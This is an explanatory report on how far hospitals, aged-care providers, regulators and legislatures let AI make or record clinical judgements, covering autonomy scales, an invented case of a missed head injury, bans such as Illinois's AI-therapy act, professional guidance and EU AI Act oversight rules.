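# Limits on delegating clinical and care decisions to AI, and where human accountability stays

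## What is being delegated, and what it means to be accountable

Hospitals and aged-care providers use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the medical literature, suggest diagnoses, score risks, draft notes and, in a few settings, act on a patient's care. Legislatures, professional regulators and the providers restrict what these tools may decide or write, and nearly all of their rules leave a person accountable for the result. These bodies disagree about how much of the work a tool may do and who that person should be.

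Most of the dispute concerns clinical judgement, meaning a decision about a person's condition, risk or treatment that calls for professional knowledge and for weighing that person's circumstances. Deciding that a blood pressure reading is nothing to worry about in a frail 90-year-old who has just stood up is a clinical judgement, whereas taking the reading off the monitor is not. Staff make such decisions in hospitals and in aged care, the paid care of older people in a residential home or their own home (called social care in Britain and usually long-term care in the United States). A hospital patient normally has a doctor within reach, but in a residential home the doctor is there only on visits, care workers do most of the daily work, and one registered nurse may cover the whole building at night.

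The best AI tools now beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right on 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. A Microsoft tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusual cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). A survey by the company Doximity found that more than half of US physicians use AI every day, as reported in Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026). In Australian aged care, nurses and care workers use ChatGPT to word their progress notes, an interviewee told the sector news site HelloCare (2026).

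### From looking things up to acting alone

People use AI for very different kinds of work, the simplest of which is looking something up. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' medical questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty. Looking something up can therefore easily become taking advice, sometimes in a field the clinician doesn't know well enough to spot a bad answer.

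Decision support software advises a clinician by offering a diagnosis, risk score or recommendation, which the clinician may accept or reject. An AI scribe listens to a consultation or dictation and drafts the clinical note, and similar software drafts prescriptions and test orders. Scribes generally rely on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes fluent answers but can produce false statements that sound confident. Other tools act, some only after a person has approved the action and a few without anyone approving the individual case. In the strict sense, delegation means only that a tool acts or decides without a person approving the particular case.

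Doctors use AI more for writing than for diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of US physicians used AI to produce discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis. Wisbey (2025) reported in newsGP, the news service of the general practitioners' college, that the share of Australian general practitioners using AI scribes rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. Those figures are rough because they come from polls of newsGP's readers, but the increase is clear.

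Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, arranged these kinds of work on a scale of five levels.

| Level | Name | Who does what | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The tool supplies information; a person does everything else | A doctor looks up the usual dose of an antibiotic for someone with kidney disease |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The tool recommends; a person decides and acts | Software scores a resident's risk of pressure sores and suggests a softer mattress |
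| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The tool prepares an action; a person approves it for that patient before it goes ahead | Software fills in an order for a blood test and a doctor presses "send" |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The tool acts alone inside limits that people set beforehand | Software renews a stable patient's blood-pressure tablets and passes any abnormal reading to a doctor |
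| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The tool manages care over time and changes the plan as results come in | Software runs a patient's diabetes treatment for months, altering doses and booking tests |

Liu and Liu name two of the steps on the scale. The step from A1 to A2 is the action-enablement boundary. At A1 the tool gives advice, and nothing happens to the patient until someone acts on it. At A2 the order is already filled in and one click releases it. Because so little human effort remains, Liu and Liu require the approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary, beyond which the tool acts without anyone approving that case at the time. People still take part by setting the limits beforehand or auditing what happened afterwards.

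Other work also emphasizes the step from advising to acting. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, treats drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency, and argues that human oversight does most good before a serious or irreversible action. The scale in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts its "critical transition point" where advice turns into delegated execution. Physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* drew the distinction without prompting. "Behind the scenes, it would organize the entire workflow," one physician said of the more autonomous kind. This agreement shows that the distinction is easy to see. It is weaker evidence about where delegation should stop, since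 the scales are proposals, and Liu and Liu themselves call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same tool to the same level.

A level of autonomy applies to a task in its workflow, not to a product. For example, when a nurse reads a fall-risk score and decides how often to check on a resident, the score is advice, at A1. If the provider then connects the score to its scheduling software, so that a low score cancels the extra visits without anyone approving the change, the task is at A3, even if the developer hasn't changed any code. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

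Most care is still at the lower end. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes current deployments as substantially human-supervised. The systems that could fill the upper levels are AI agents, which plan towards a goal, operate other software and adjust to what they find. Ardic (2026) reviewed the evidence on them in *Clinical AI agents* and found mostly technical validation, prototypes and conceptual frameworks, with relatively few prospective studies in routine care. There are nevertheless serious proposals for A3. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system act alone on a subset of patients and support the clinician on the rest.

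### An invented case: a fall in a residential home

The following case is invented. A woman of 84 who lives in a residential aged-care home falls in her bathroom one evening. A care worker finds her sitting up and talking, helps her to bed, and dictates an account into an AI tool that the provider has bought. The worker says that the woman slipped, feels all right, and may have knocked her head on the basin. The tool turns this into a progress note that reads well but leaves out the possible knock to the head and rates the risk as low. The registered nurse on duty, who is looking after the whole home, reads the note and signs it without going to see the resident. Nobody starts the repeated checks of alertness and pupils that would normally follow a suspected head injury. By morning the woman is hard to wake, and doctors at the hospital find bleeding inside her skull.

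Parts of this are close to ordinary practice. The interviewee who told HelloCare about the use of ChatGPT gave language barriers as one reason. They said that staff often end up with incorrect words because they do not fully understand the ones on the screen, and that this causes clinical problems. Ausmed, a training company for health and care workers, describes widespread "shadow use", in which staff rely on AI tools in daily work, often with no formal policy from their employer. The provider in the invented case, by contrast, knows that its staff have the tool.

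The low rating is advice, so it belongs at A1. The note is harder to place. A progress note is not an order, but it resembles A2 because software prepares it and the nurse's signature puts it into effect. Her approval was explicit and specific to this resident, but it was probably not informed, since she had only the draft to go on. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, which sorts clinical tasks into tiers by how safely a hospital can delegate them, puts draft documentation in a tier of low-risk, readily verifiable work. That may be true of a letter whose content the doctor already knows, but to verify a note about a fall she did not see, the nurse has to ask the care worker or walk to the room.

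### Who answers, and to whom

Several parties might have to answer for the missed injury, in different ways. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes professional accountability, legal liability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, which people tend to lump together as "responsibility" in everyday talk.

Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear professional or institutional consequences for it. The body that registers a nurse or doctor can ask why they signed, and it can attach conditions to their registration or take it away. It can act on poor practice without a lawsuit, even if the patient came to no harm.

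Liability means being legally required to pay compensation or a penalty. A claim for compensation commonly starts from a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone who depends on you. Liability and professional accountability can fall to different parties. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness, while only the employee has to answer to her professional board.

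The provider's governance duty covers everything it decided before the evening of the fall: which tool to buy, whether anyone tested it on dictated accounts of falls, what staff learned about its mistakes, and how many nurses were on shift. It also covers the response, such as investigating the incident and telling the family. Managers have to answer for those choices even if the nurse did nothing wrong.

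A regulator has a different kind of oversight: it sets conditions, inspects and imposes sanctions, but does not look after the resident. In Australia, the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission does this for aged-care providers, and the Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates software that counts as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise treats some decision support as a device and some as outside its rules. Australia has no dedicated legislation on AI in aged care, so, as HelloCare explains, providers have to apply their existing obligations.

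Even with so many parties involved, there can be tasks that nobody is responsible for. Agyei uses "accountability vacuum" for a gap in how organisations assign and carry out responsibilities, and notes that some law still applies. In the invented case, the nurse might assume that the provider had checked whether the tool drops details, the provider might assume that the developer had, and the developer might be counting on the nurse to do it.

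The tool cannot fill that gap, because it can hold none of the four responsibilities. It has no professional registration to lose. It has no money of its own, and in law it is a thing that people make, sell and use, so a legal claim over it is brought against one of them. It cannot be responsible for governance, because it cannot roster a second nurse or withdraw itself from service. It has no regulatory powers, because those come from a legislature. An LLM can generate a fluent explanation of the low rating, which may look like half of accountability, but the other half is facing consequences if the explanation is bad, and software cannot do that.

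*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of outsourcing. A hospital can buy computing services, but a clinical recommendation is "not a transferable unit of output", because professional and regulatory rules tie responsibility for it to the role of the person who makes it.

Legislatures can change the current law. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would let AI systems qualify as legally recognised prescribers. But the software would still have nothing to lose. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) argues that as prescribing passes to autonomous systems, liability may fall on clinicians who can no longer control the outcome.

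### How a check can fail

A person who must answer for the tool's output needs a real chance to catch its mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, and calls the clinician the "final filter". Human review means that a person checks an output before it takes effect. Override is the power to replace the tool's result with one's own. Staff who can review but not override may see an error and be unable to correct it.

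Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny, even against contrary evidence. AHRQ links this bias especially to time pressure and heavy workloads, and distinguishes it from automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially when the system is highly reliable. Improving a tool can therefore make its reviewers less watchful.

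The resulting errors take two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the tool. The nurse makes one if she leaves the resident to sleep because she read "low risk" on the screen. An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no prompt. For example, if the software normally displays a warning whenever a dictated account mentions the head, a nurse who relies on that warning may never ask the care worker about the woman's head when no warning appears.

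### Four positions on how far delegation may go

Some hold that only a person may make a clinical judgement or write it into the record, a rule that would have kept the tool from rating the woman's risk. Others would let AI draft and advise if a named clinician checks the output and answers for it. A third position is that employers and developers should share the duty of care with the clinician who signs. Jia and colleagues defend the most permissive position, that AI may make some clinical decisions by itself within limits people set in advance.

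## The case that only a person may make or record a clinical judgement

The strictest of the four positions is that a person must make every clinical judgement and write it into the record. "Clinical decisions will always be people decisions," said Kim Adamson, chief operating officer of the Australian provider Mosaic Community Care, at an industry event described in Ausmed's *10 Takeaways from Perth*. The other aged-care executives on the panel agreed. But one of them works for an organisation that has an AI care-planning tool, with staff checking its output at each stage, so agreeing that people should decide does not necessarily mean agreeing to keep AI out of the record.

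### What hospitals and aged-care providers have banned

Public hospital systems in Australia and New Zealand wrote some of the clearest bans in 2023 and 2024, when staff were starting to use ChatGPT. Most of these bans concern generative AI, which is software, including LLMs, that produces new text or images. In Victoria, the health department and its safety agency opposed any clinical use of generative AI that was not on the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods, the national list of medicines and devices that companies may supply. Safer Care Victoria's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Local Governance Models* (2023) defined clinical use as anything that "influences, advises, or impacts the clinical decision making and/or delivery of care".

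Monash Health, a public hospital network in Melbourne, adopted the state's guidance as its own policy in February 2024 (Monash Health, *New State Guidelines*, 2024). Its longer notice to staff, *Using Generative AI*, listed the tasks that the ban covered. New South Wales took a similar position in NSW Health's *Advice on the use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In September 2023, New Zealand's national health service, Health New Zealand, told staff not to use generative AI for clinical decisions or patient documentation (McBeth, *Te Whatu Ora advises against using Generative AI in health*, 2023).

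Aged-care organisations have written their own rules. Bottomley's *AI Usage Policy* sets out what carers may do at edyn.care, a British home-care company. LeadingAge Illinois, a US association of aged-care providers, published its *Artificial Intelligence Policy Template* (2025) for members to adapt.

| Policy | What staff may not do | What staff may do | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monash Health | Use unregulated generative AI for discharge summaries, summaries of patient records, triage chatbots, or notes and translations made from a consultation | Draft non-clinical emails, summarise research, prepare training material | Confidentiality, inaccurate or biased output, no way to see how the tool reached its answer |
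| NSW Health, 2024 | Use unregulated generative AI for any clinical purpose; enter a patient's name and condition to get a draft letter | Summarise a public article, collect ideas for a team event; use private tools with approval | Privacy law, medical-device regulation |
| Health New Zealand, 2023 | Use LLMs or generative AI for clinical decisions, documents about a patient, or personalised advice | Use them for other purposes, if staff check the output and enter no confidential data | No validation for health care, privacy, false output, bias, Māori control of Māori data |
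| Bottomley, for edyn.care | Use AI for diagnosis or for safeguarding decisions (those about suspected abuse or neglect); upload care plans, care notes or medication records without company approval | Draft general messages, proofread, make templates | Confidentiality, professional judgement, person-centred care |
| LeadingAge Illinois | Let AI decide about care or services without human review; replace essential human care | Use fall detection, medication dispensers, predictive health monitoring | Residents' rights and dignity, quality of care |

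Only Monash Health and Health New Zealand, in its 2023 wording, come close to holding that only a person may make or record a clinical judgement, because both kept AI out of the record as well as the decision. The Australian hospital bans also depend on the software's regulatory status. Safer Care Victoria's stated objection to a product no longer applies once the regulator registers it for a clinical use. The bans therefore cover general chatbots and don't settle whether a tested medical tool could do the same work.

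The aged-care rules are weaker. edyn.care tells carers that care decisions must never rely "solely" on AI, which still allows AI advice. The LeadingAge Illinois template accepts an AI decision once a person has reviewed it. Helping Hands Home Care, another British home-care company, lets staff use AI-drafted care notes if they verify them first (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2025). Managers who say that AI must never decide are often defending the next position, in which AI drafts and a named person checks.

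Some hospital systems have since loosened their rules. The later version of Health New Zealand's *Generative AI and Large Language Models* still bars using AI for clinical decisions and personalised advice, but drops its ban on using AI for patient documentation. Health New Zealand now endorses the paid version of Heidi, an AI scribe. NSW Health's *Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) introduced what the agency calls a risk-based approach. Western Australia allows approved tools in clinical work as long as a qualified clinician makes the final decision, and WA Health's *Artificial Intelligence Standard* (2025) counts confirming the consultation record as one of those decisions.

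### The Illinois Act

Illinois has put part of the strict position into law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's ban on AI therapy, the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, on August 4, 2025, and it took effect immediately (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy*, 2025). The Act covers services that diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. This applies in any setting, so it includes a social worker treating a nursing-home resident for depression.

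Under the Act, nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A professional who uses AI may not let it

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
- detect emotions or mental states;
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval.

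The last item is more lenient than the others because it lets a therapist use an AI-drafted treatment plan after reviewing and approving it. It is unlawful for the software to counsel a client even if a therapist reviews its work.

The Act permits the use of AI for administrative and supplementary support. Administrative support covers scheduling, billing and general messages that contain no therapeutic advice. Supplementary support includes analysing anonymised data, finding outside services, and "preparing and maintaining client records, including therapy notes". Illinois therapists may therefore use AI scribes. If the tool records or transcribes the session, the client or the client's legal representative must first receive written notice of the AI's purpose and consent to its use. Accepting a general terms-of-use document doesn't count as consent. The professional remains fully responsible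 for the output.

These provisions fit together awkwardly. A therapy note normally describes the client's mood. Scribe software can write down a therapist's remark that a client seems low, but if it infers low mood from the client's voice, it has arguably detected a mental state. The statute has no rule for telling these cases apart in a finished note.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a civil penalty on individuals or companies of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing, depending on the harm and the circumstances. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials are exempt. The definition of "licensed professional" leaves out physicians, so as worded, the list of forbidden uses does not apply to psychiatrists. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add a limited exemption for research.

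Two other states passed laws on AI in mental health earlier in 2025. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, like the Illinois Act, stops providers from using AI to deliver mental health care directly to patients but allows administrative uses. Utah's House Bill 452 is less strict and lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that users are talking to a machine.

### Reasons that better tools would weaken

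Several reasons for these bans concern faults in current software, one being that its false statements are hard to spot. Health New Zealand warns that an invented answer can look as if it came from a medical source, and that the same question can produce a different answer each time, so asking again is not a reliable check. Errors are even harder to spot for aged-care staff who use ChatGPT because they are unsure of their English. Karina Peace, a consultant who works with more than 40 Australian providers, said in HelloCare's *AI use for progress notes is causing serious privacy and clinical risks* (2026) that wrongly chosen words can describe outcomes that never happened. This is one consultant's impression, not based on a count of errors, but the problem she describes is plausible.

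Another reason is that nobody has tested the software for this work. Safer Care Victoria advised hospitals to ask for evidence specific to the intended use, even for non-clinical tools. A chatbot that summarises journal articles well may be bad at deciding which of a resident's 14 medicines belong in a summary. Developers can answer this objection by running the tests and, where the law treats the product as a medical device, registering it.

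Privacy is a separate problem that a more accurate model would not solve. When a nurse pastes a progress note into a public chatbot, the company behind it may store the text overseas or use it for training. Peace told HelloCare that several of her contacts said authorities had investigated more than one aged-care provider within a year over privacy breaches involving AI tools. Providers can deal with much of this through contracts and private systems. Health New Zealand, for instance, endorsed Heidi only after privacy and security reviews, and did not endorse the free version.

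The tool also hasn't examined the patient. In the invented case of the fall, the software had only what the care worker dictated. It could not feel the woman's scalp for swelling or notice that she was answering more slowly than she had at lunch. Cameras and sensors could narrow this gap, though they are unlikely to close it soon. The argument also counts against careless human practice, because the nurse who signed the note hadn't examined the woman either. It is a better reason to require that someone examine the patient than to restrict who writes the note.

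### Reasons that would remain

Other reasons would still apply to a tool that was accurate, registered and private, and the most formal of these is licensing. The stated purpose of the Illinois Act is to ensure that qualified, licensed or certified professionals deliver therapy, and software would not hold a licence however accurate it became. But a legislature could give software an equivalent status, as the Healthy Technology Act would for prescribing, so the licensing argument is more a description of the present system than a justification for it.

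Illinois officials also described the law as "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers", as quoted by Data Privacy + Security Insider. That reason would still apply however much AI improved, and would probably become more pressing. Protecting jobs is a legitimate concern for a legislature, but it isn't evidence that patients do better under a ban.

Dementia can prevent people from correcting errors in their own records, a problem that matters most in aged care. A hospital patient who reads "no head injury" in a discharge letter can often object, but a resident with dementia may not remember the fall or be able to explain that the note is wrong. The template from LeadingAge Illinois gives residents the right to see and correct data that AI has collected, and has providers inform legal representatives about the systems. These protections are useful,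 but a daughter who lives an hour away would not know what happened when the resident fell. A more accurate tool would make fewer mistakes about such residents, but they still might not be able to correct the ones it did make. Health New Zealand also lists older people among the groups that training data may under-represent or misrepresent, so errors could be more common among the people least able to correct them.

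A human author can make the same mistakes about the same residents. The strict view can still claim that a care worker who saw the fall and wrote the note remembers it, and that a nurse can question that worker the next morning. If software wrote the note and the worker barely read it, the nurse may learn less by asking.

The last reason is that someone has to be accountable for the outcome. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School argued this in an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and electronic records, and they expect it to take on more of that work. Their argument is about what they call management, which means choosing the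 tests, treatments and follow-up that suit a particular patient.

Parsons and Rodman argue that managing a patient's condition has no single correct answer, because it involves choosing which risks this patient should accept. Suppose software correctly finds an irregular heartbeat in a woman of 88 and recommends a blood thinner to prevent a stroke, as a guideline would. She falls often, bleeds easily, and says she would rather risk a stroke than spend her last years going in and out of hospital. Trials tend to leave out people like her. Parsons and Rodman hold that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, and that "someone must answer for that deviation".

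They then argue that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again also thinks about preserving the relationship if things go badly. They add that ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in what follows. Otherwise, a hospital could meet the demand for accountability by paying a doctor to sign whatever the software produced.

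This is the best argument for the strict position because it does not depend on AI being bad at medicine, but it has gaps. Whether personal stakes improve decisions is an empirical question, and fear of blame can also push doctors towards tests and treatments that mainly protect the doctor. The point about seeing the patient again applies more to a family physician than to an agency nurse covering one night shift in a home she may never revisit.

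The argument also supports a narrower rule than the bans at Monash Health or in early New Zealand policy. Parsons and Rodman want doctors to welcome AI's growing accuracy. Their reasoning would allow a doctor to take a diagnosis from software, and perhaps a first draft of the plan, but the doctor would still have to think about what to do for the particular patient.

### Hidden use

Critics say bans lead staff to hide their use of AI. After Health New Zealand sent staff a memo about AI, the Public Service Association, a union, objected that it opened by threatening disciplinary action. In a statement carried by the news site Scoop, the union called this "a warning shot that will make staff afraid to ask questions". It accepted that AI in health care needs careful regulation, but asked for training and approved tools. It also pointed out that the government had forced cuts to the service's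 digital and IT support teams, and suggested that staff might be making do with free tools as a result.

Unsanctioned use does happen. An early pilot study at the University of Oxford found that some British care providers were writing care plans with ChatGPT and Google's Bard, according to AOL's *Warning over use in UK of unregulated AI chatbots*. But bans can't be the only cause, because the "shadow use" that Ausmed describes often happens where there is no formal policy. Heavy paperwork, poor software and language barriers would push staff towards chatbots with or without a ban. None of these accounts compares hidden use before and after a ban, so they can't show whether a ban reduces or increases it.

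Defenders of restrictions reply that a rule needs practical support. Peace recommends that providers block public chatbots on their networks and buy a safer system if staff need help with documentation. edyn.care asks carers to report at once if they upload sensitive information by accident, and Health New Zealand invites staff to bring ideas for using AI to its expert group. More than 100 Australian aged-care organisations have adopted shared guidelines on generative AI, according to CHSP Provider Hub's *Updated Guidelines For The Responsible Use Of Generative AI In Aged Care* (2026). These measures answer only part of the objection, because blocking a website on the home's computers doesn't stop a care worker from using it on their own phone, and a worker who expects punishment is unlikely to report a mistake. The objection applies most strongly to bans that offer no approved alternative.

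### Where a clinical judgement begins

The strict position also needs a boundary around clinical judgement, and existing policies draw it in different places. Monash Health treated a summary of a patient's notes as a clinical use. The Illinois General Assembly classed therapy notes as supplementary support. Read literally, Safer Care Victoria's definition could even cover software that rosters nurses, since staffing affects the delivery of care.

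Fall sensors show how hard it is to maintain the boundary between informing a clinical judgement and making one. Curtin Heritage Living, an Australian provider, spent a year consulting staff before it put AI sensors in residents' rooms, and over 90% of families agreed to them. Its managing director, David Cox, told the Perth panel that residents can now lock their doors at night instead of having staff come in to check on them, which is a real gain in privacy and dignity. But a nurse who looks in at 2 a.m. makes a small clinical judgement about whether the resident is all right. If staff now go in only when the sensors raise an alert, the software makes that judgement on most nights, even though Cox says that AI is there to inform decisions.

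Supporters of the strict view can reply that rules don't need a perfect definition. Monash Health and the Illinois legislature both listed specific tasks, so staff can follow the rules without deciding what counts as a judgement. Safer Care Victoria told hospitals to consider each non-clinical use separately through a local committee. A deliberately wide definition also makes sense while nobody knows which uses are safe. But lists go out of date, and they work best for tools that somebody recognises as AI. A sensor bought to prevent falls may never come before the committee that reviews chatbots.

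### The cost of refusing

Refusing a better tool can also harm people. If software finds diagnoses that doctors miss, a hospital that forbids the software will miss some of those diagnoses. Staff lose time as well. Peace, who supports tighter control, told HelloCare that documentation takes staff away from delivering care. Adamson said an early trial at Mosaic was saving about 38 hours for each new client it signed up, which is the company's own figure. In the United States, LeadingAge, which represents non-profit aged-care providers, has asked the federal health department for money and technical help so that nursing homes can adopt AI.

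Defenders of the bans answer that a good score on written cases does not show that patients do better when staff use the tool on a ward or in a residential home. They can add that most of the hospital bans did not cover registered medical software. Parsons and Rodman avoid much of the objection by welcoming AI in diagnosis, where its advantage is best documented. These replies were strong in 2023, when the tools were new and there was little evidence about them, but they are now weaker for diagnosis and note-taking. A ban is easier to defend if it includes a way for products to earn approval, as Heidi did in New Zealand.

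The comparison also depends on the setting. For a nurse alone in a residential home at night, or a care worker waiting for a call back, even a mediocre tool might be better than having nobody to ask. A defender of the strict view can reply that the home should arrange an on-call doctor, and that software that makes low staffing tolerable will help it persist. That is a reasonable argument about how to fund and staff aged care, but it does little to help residents who fall before staffing improves.

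## The case that AI may draft and advise if a named clinician checks

Most regulators of doctors and nurses let practitioners use AI for advice and drafts, on condition that whoever relies on an output is accountable for it. On Liu and Liu's scale, this allows advice (A1) and actions that a person confirms (A2), but not actions that a tool takes without anyone approving the case (A3).

### What Australian clinicians have to do

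The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) works with a national board for each profession to register doctors, nurses and other practitioners. Ahpra's *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, last reviewed in August 2024, applies the boards' existing codes of conduct to AI. Its main principles are accountability, understanding, transparency and informed consent, and it also includes ethical and legal duties, such as holding suitable insurance. The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies* (2024) directs nurses to the same principles.

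Ahpra requires practitioners to "apply human judgment to any output of AI", even if the Therapeutic Goods Administration has approved the tool. A nurse who relies on a registered fall-risk tool is still accountable for that choice. By contrast, several of the hospital bans of 2023 and 2024 no longer applied once a product was registered.

Understanding means knowing enough to use the tool safely. At a minimum, practitioners should read about how the developer trained and tested the tool, what it is for, and where they should not use it. A nurse should know, for example, whether the developer tested it on people over 85, but she doesn't need to know how it calculates a score.

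Practitioners' duties to tell patients about AI and obtain consent depend on how they use it. A practitioner whose imaging software includes AI need not explain how it works, but one who uses AI to record a consultation has to explain more and obtain informed consent, partly because recording a private conversation without consent may be a crime.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) is more practical and follows the stages of the work in order. Ahpra's guidance isn't arranged this way, but most of its duties fit the same stages.

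| Stage | Ahpra | Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Read the product information; make sure that someone has tested the tool for the purpose; obtain consent if it needs the patient's data | Review the evidence, and reconsider the tool if the evidence is poor; use only tools that the organisation has authorised or supplied; confirm where patient data is stored |
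| During use | Tell the patient about the AI and consider any concerns; apply judgement to every output | Review outputs promptly, ideally by the end of the consultation; correct errors; act on alerts and record the action; guard against automation bias |
| After use | Check that AI-drafted records are accurate and relevant; ideally, note the patient's answer about consent | Label records that AI helped to create; monitor accuracy over time; report harm and near misses; look out for updates that change what the tool does |

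The last of these duties is easy to miss. If an update makes an AI scribe start recommending tests in its summaries, the scribe becomes a medical device under Australian law, and the clinicians using it may not be told about the change.

The guide also advises clinicians to investigate further if an output contradicts their clinical intuition. That is sensible, but it doesn't help when a wrong output sounds right. In the invented case of the fall, the low risk rating matched the care worker's report that the resident felt all right, so the nurse had no contradiction to investigate.

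Both documents are addressed to clinicians. The lawyers Gordon, Burrett and Etchegaray (2024), in *Ahpra introduces AI guidance for health practitioners*, point out that Ahpra's guidance does not bind clinicians' employers. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission applies a similar rule to its own staff, who may ask AI to recommend a course of action but must verify the output and make every final decision. That rule does not cover the nurses and care workers in the homes the Commission inspects.

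### Doctors in Britain and New Zealand

Britain's General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors, divides responsibility more clearly than Ahpra. Under the GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, while those who created, tested or updated the tool remain responsible for that work once it is in use. Ahpra wants "the user/organisation" to test tools before clinical use but doesn't specify which of the two must do it. An individual nurse can't run a validation study, so the GMC's division is more realistic.

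Few British cases show what counts as an adequate check. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received its first four referrals about AI in 2025 and one more in 2026 by the time Patient Safety Learning (2026) reported the figures. Only one of the referrals had led to a full investigation. A government commission has called for clearer guidance on what professionals are responsible for when they use AI (Bone, 2026, *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*). The government has since accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations (Healthcare Today, 2026, *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*).

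New Zealand's newer rules are softer in one respect. In its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026), the Medical Council of New Zealand asks doctors to check outputs only "as far as is reasonably practicable". Doctors may use AI only for work they are already competent to do, and they must be able to interpret the output for the particular patient. They may not have a chatbot or avatar impersonate them, because their registration belongs to them as individuals.

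The Medical Council also wants doctors to document AI use that influences a clinical decision. If they reject a recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient, they should write down why. Those reasons would help anyone who later investigates the case. But the rule makes disagreeing with the software slightly more work than agreeing with it, which gives tired doctors an incentive to agree.

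### What LeadingAge asked for in aged care

LeadingAge put a similar position to the US federal health department in February 2026. It wants AI in clinical care to be "supportive, not determinative". It recommends that a health professional review AI-influenced decisions as part of normal workflow, that people be able to appeal against those decisions, and that the companies and providers behind a tool be accountable for its errors. A right of appeal goes further than a right to ask questions because it gives a resident or her family a way to change the result.

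LeadingAge also wants tools to be accurate at least 95% of the time. A single accuracy figure can mislead when dangerous cases are rare. Suppose one in 50 residents who fall has a serious head injury. A tool that rated every fall as low risk would be right 98% of the time and miss all of those injuries. Providers therefore need to know what share of serious cases a tool detects and how many false alarms it raises. Even if a tool's errors were harmless on average, 95% accuracy would leave the reviewer about one wrong output to find in every 20.

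### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Professional guidance is about the person who uses the tool. The European Union's AI Act also places duties on the company that makes it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to

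- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it so that it stops safely.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, although "support" could be read to include it.

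The duty concerning automation bias is the weakest of these. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law, by focusing on the companies that supply AI, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A company might try to meet the duty by putting a warning in the manual, but the warning would not give a nurse more time to check. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, complained more broadly in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

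Article 14 does not yet apply to medical AI. In July 2026 the EU published a law that postponed the high-risk rules (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028 (Morgan Lewis, *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments*, 2026). A company that has lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before then can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a system in 2029 that doesn't have to comply with Article 14.

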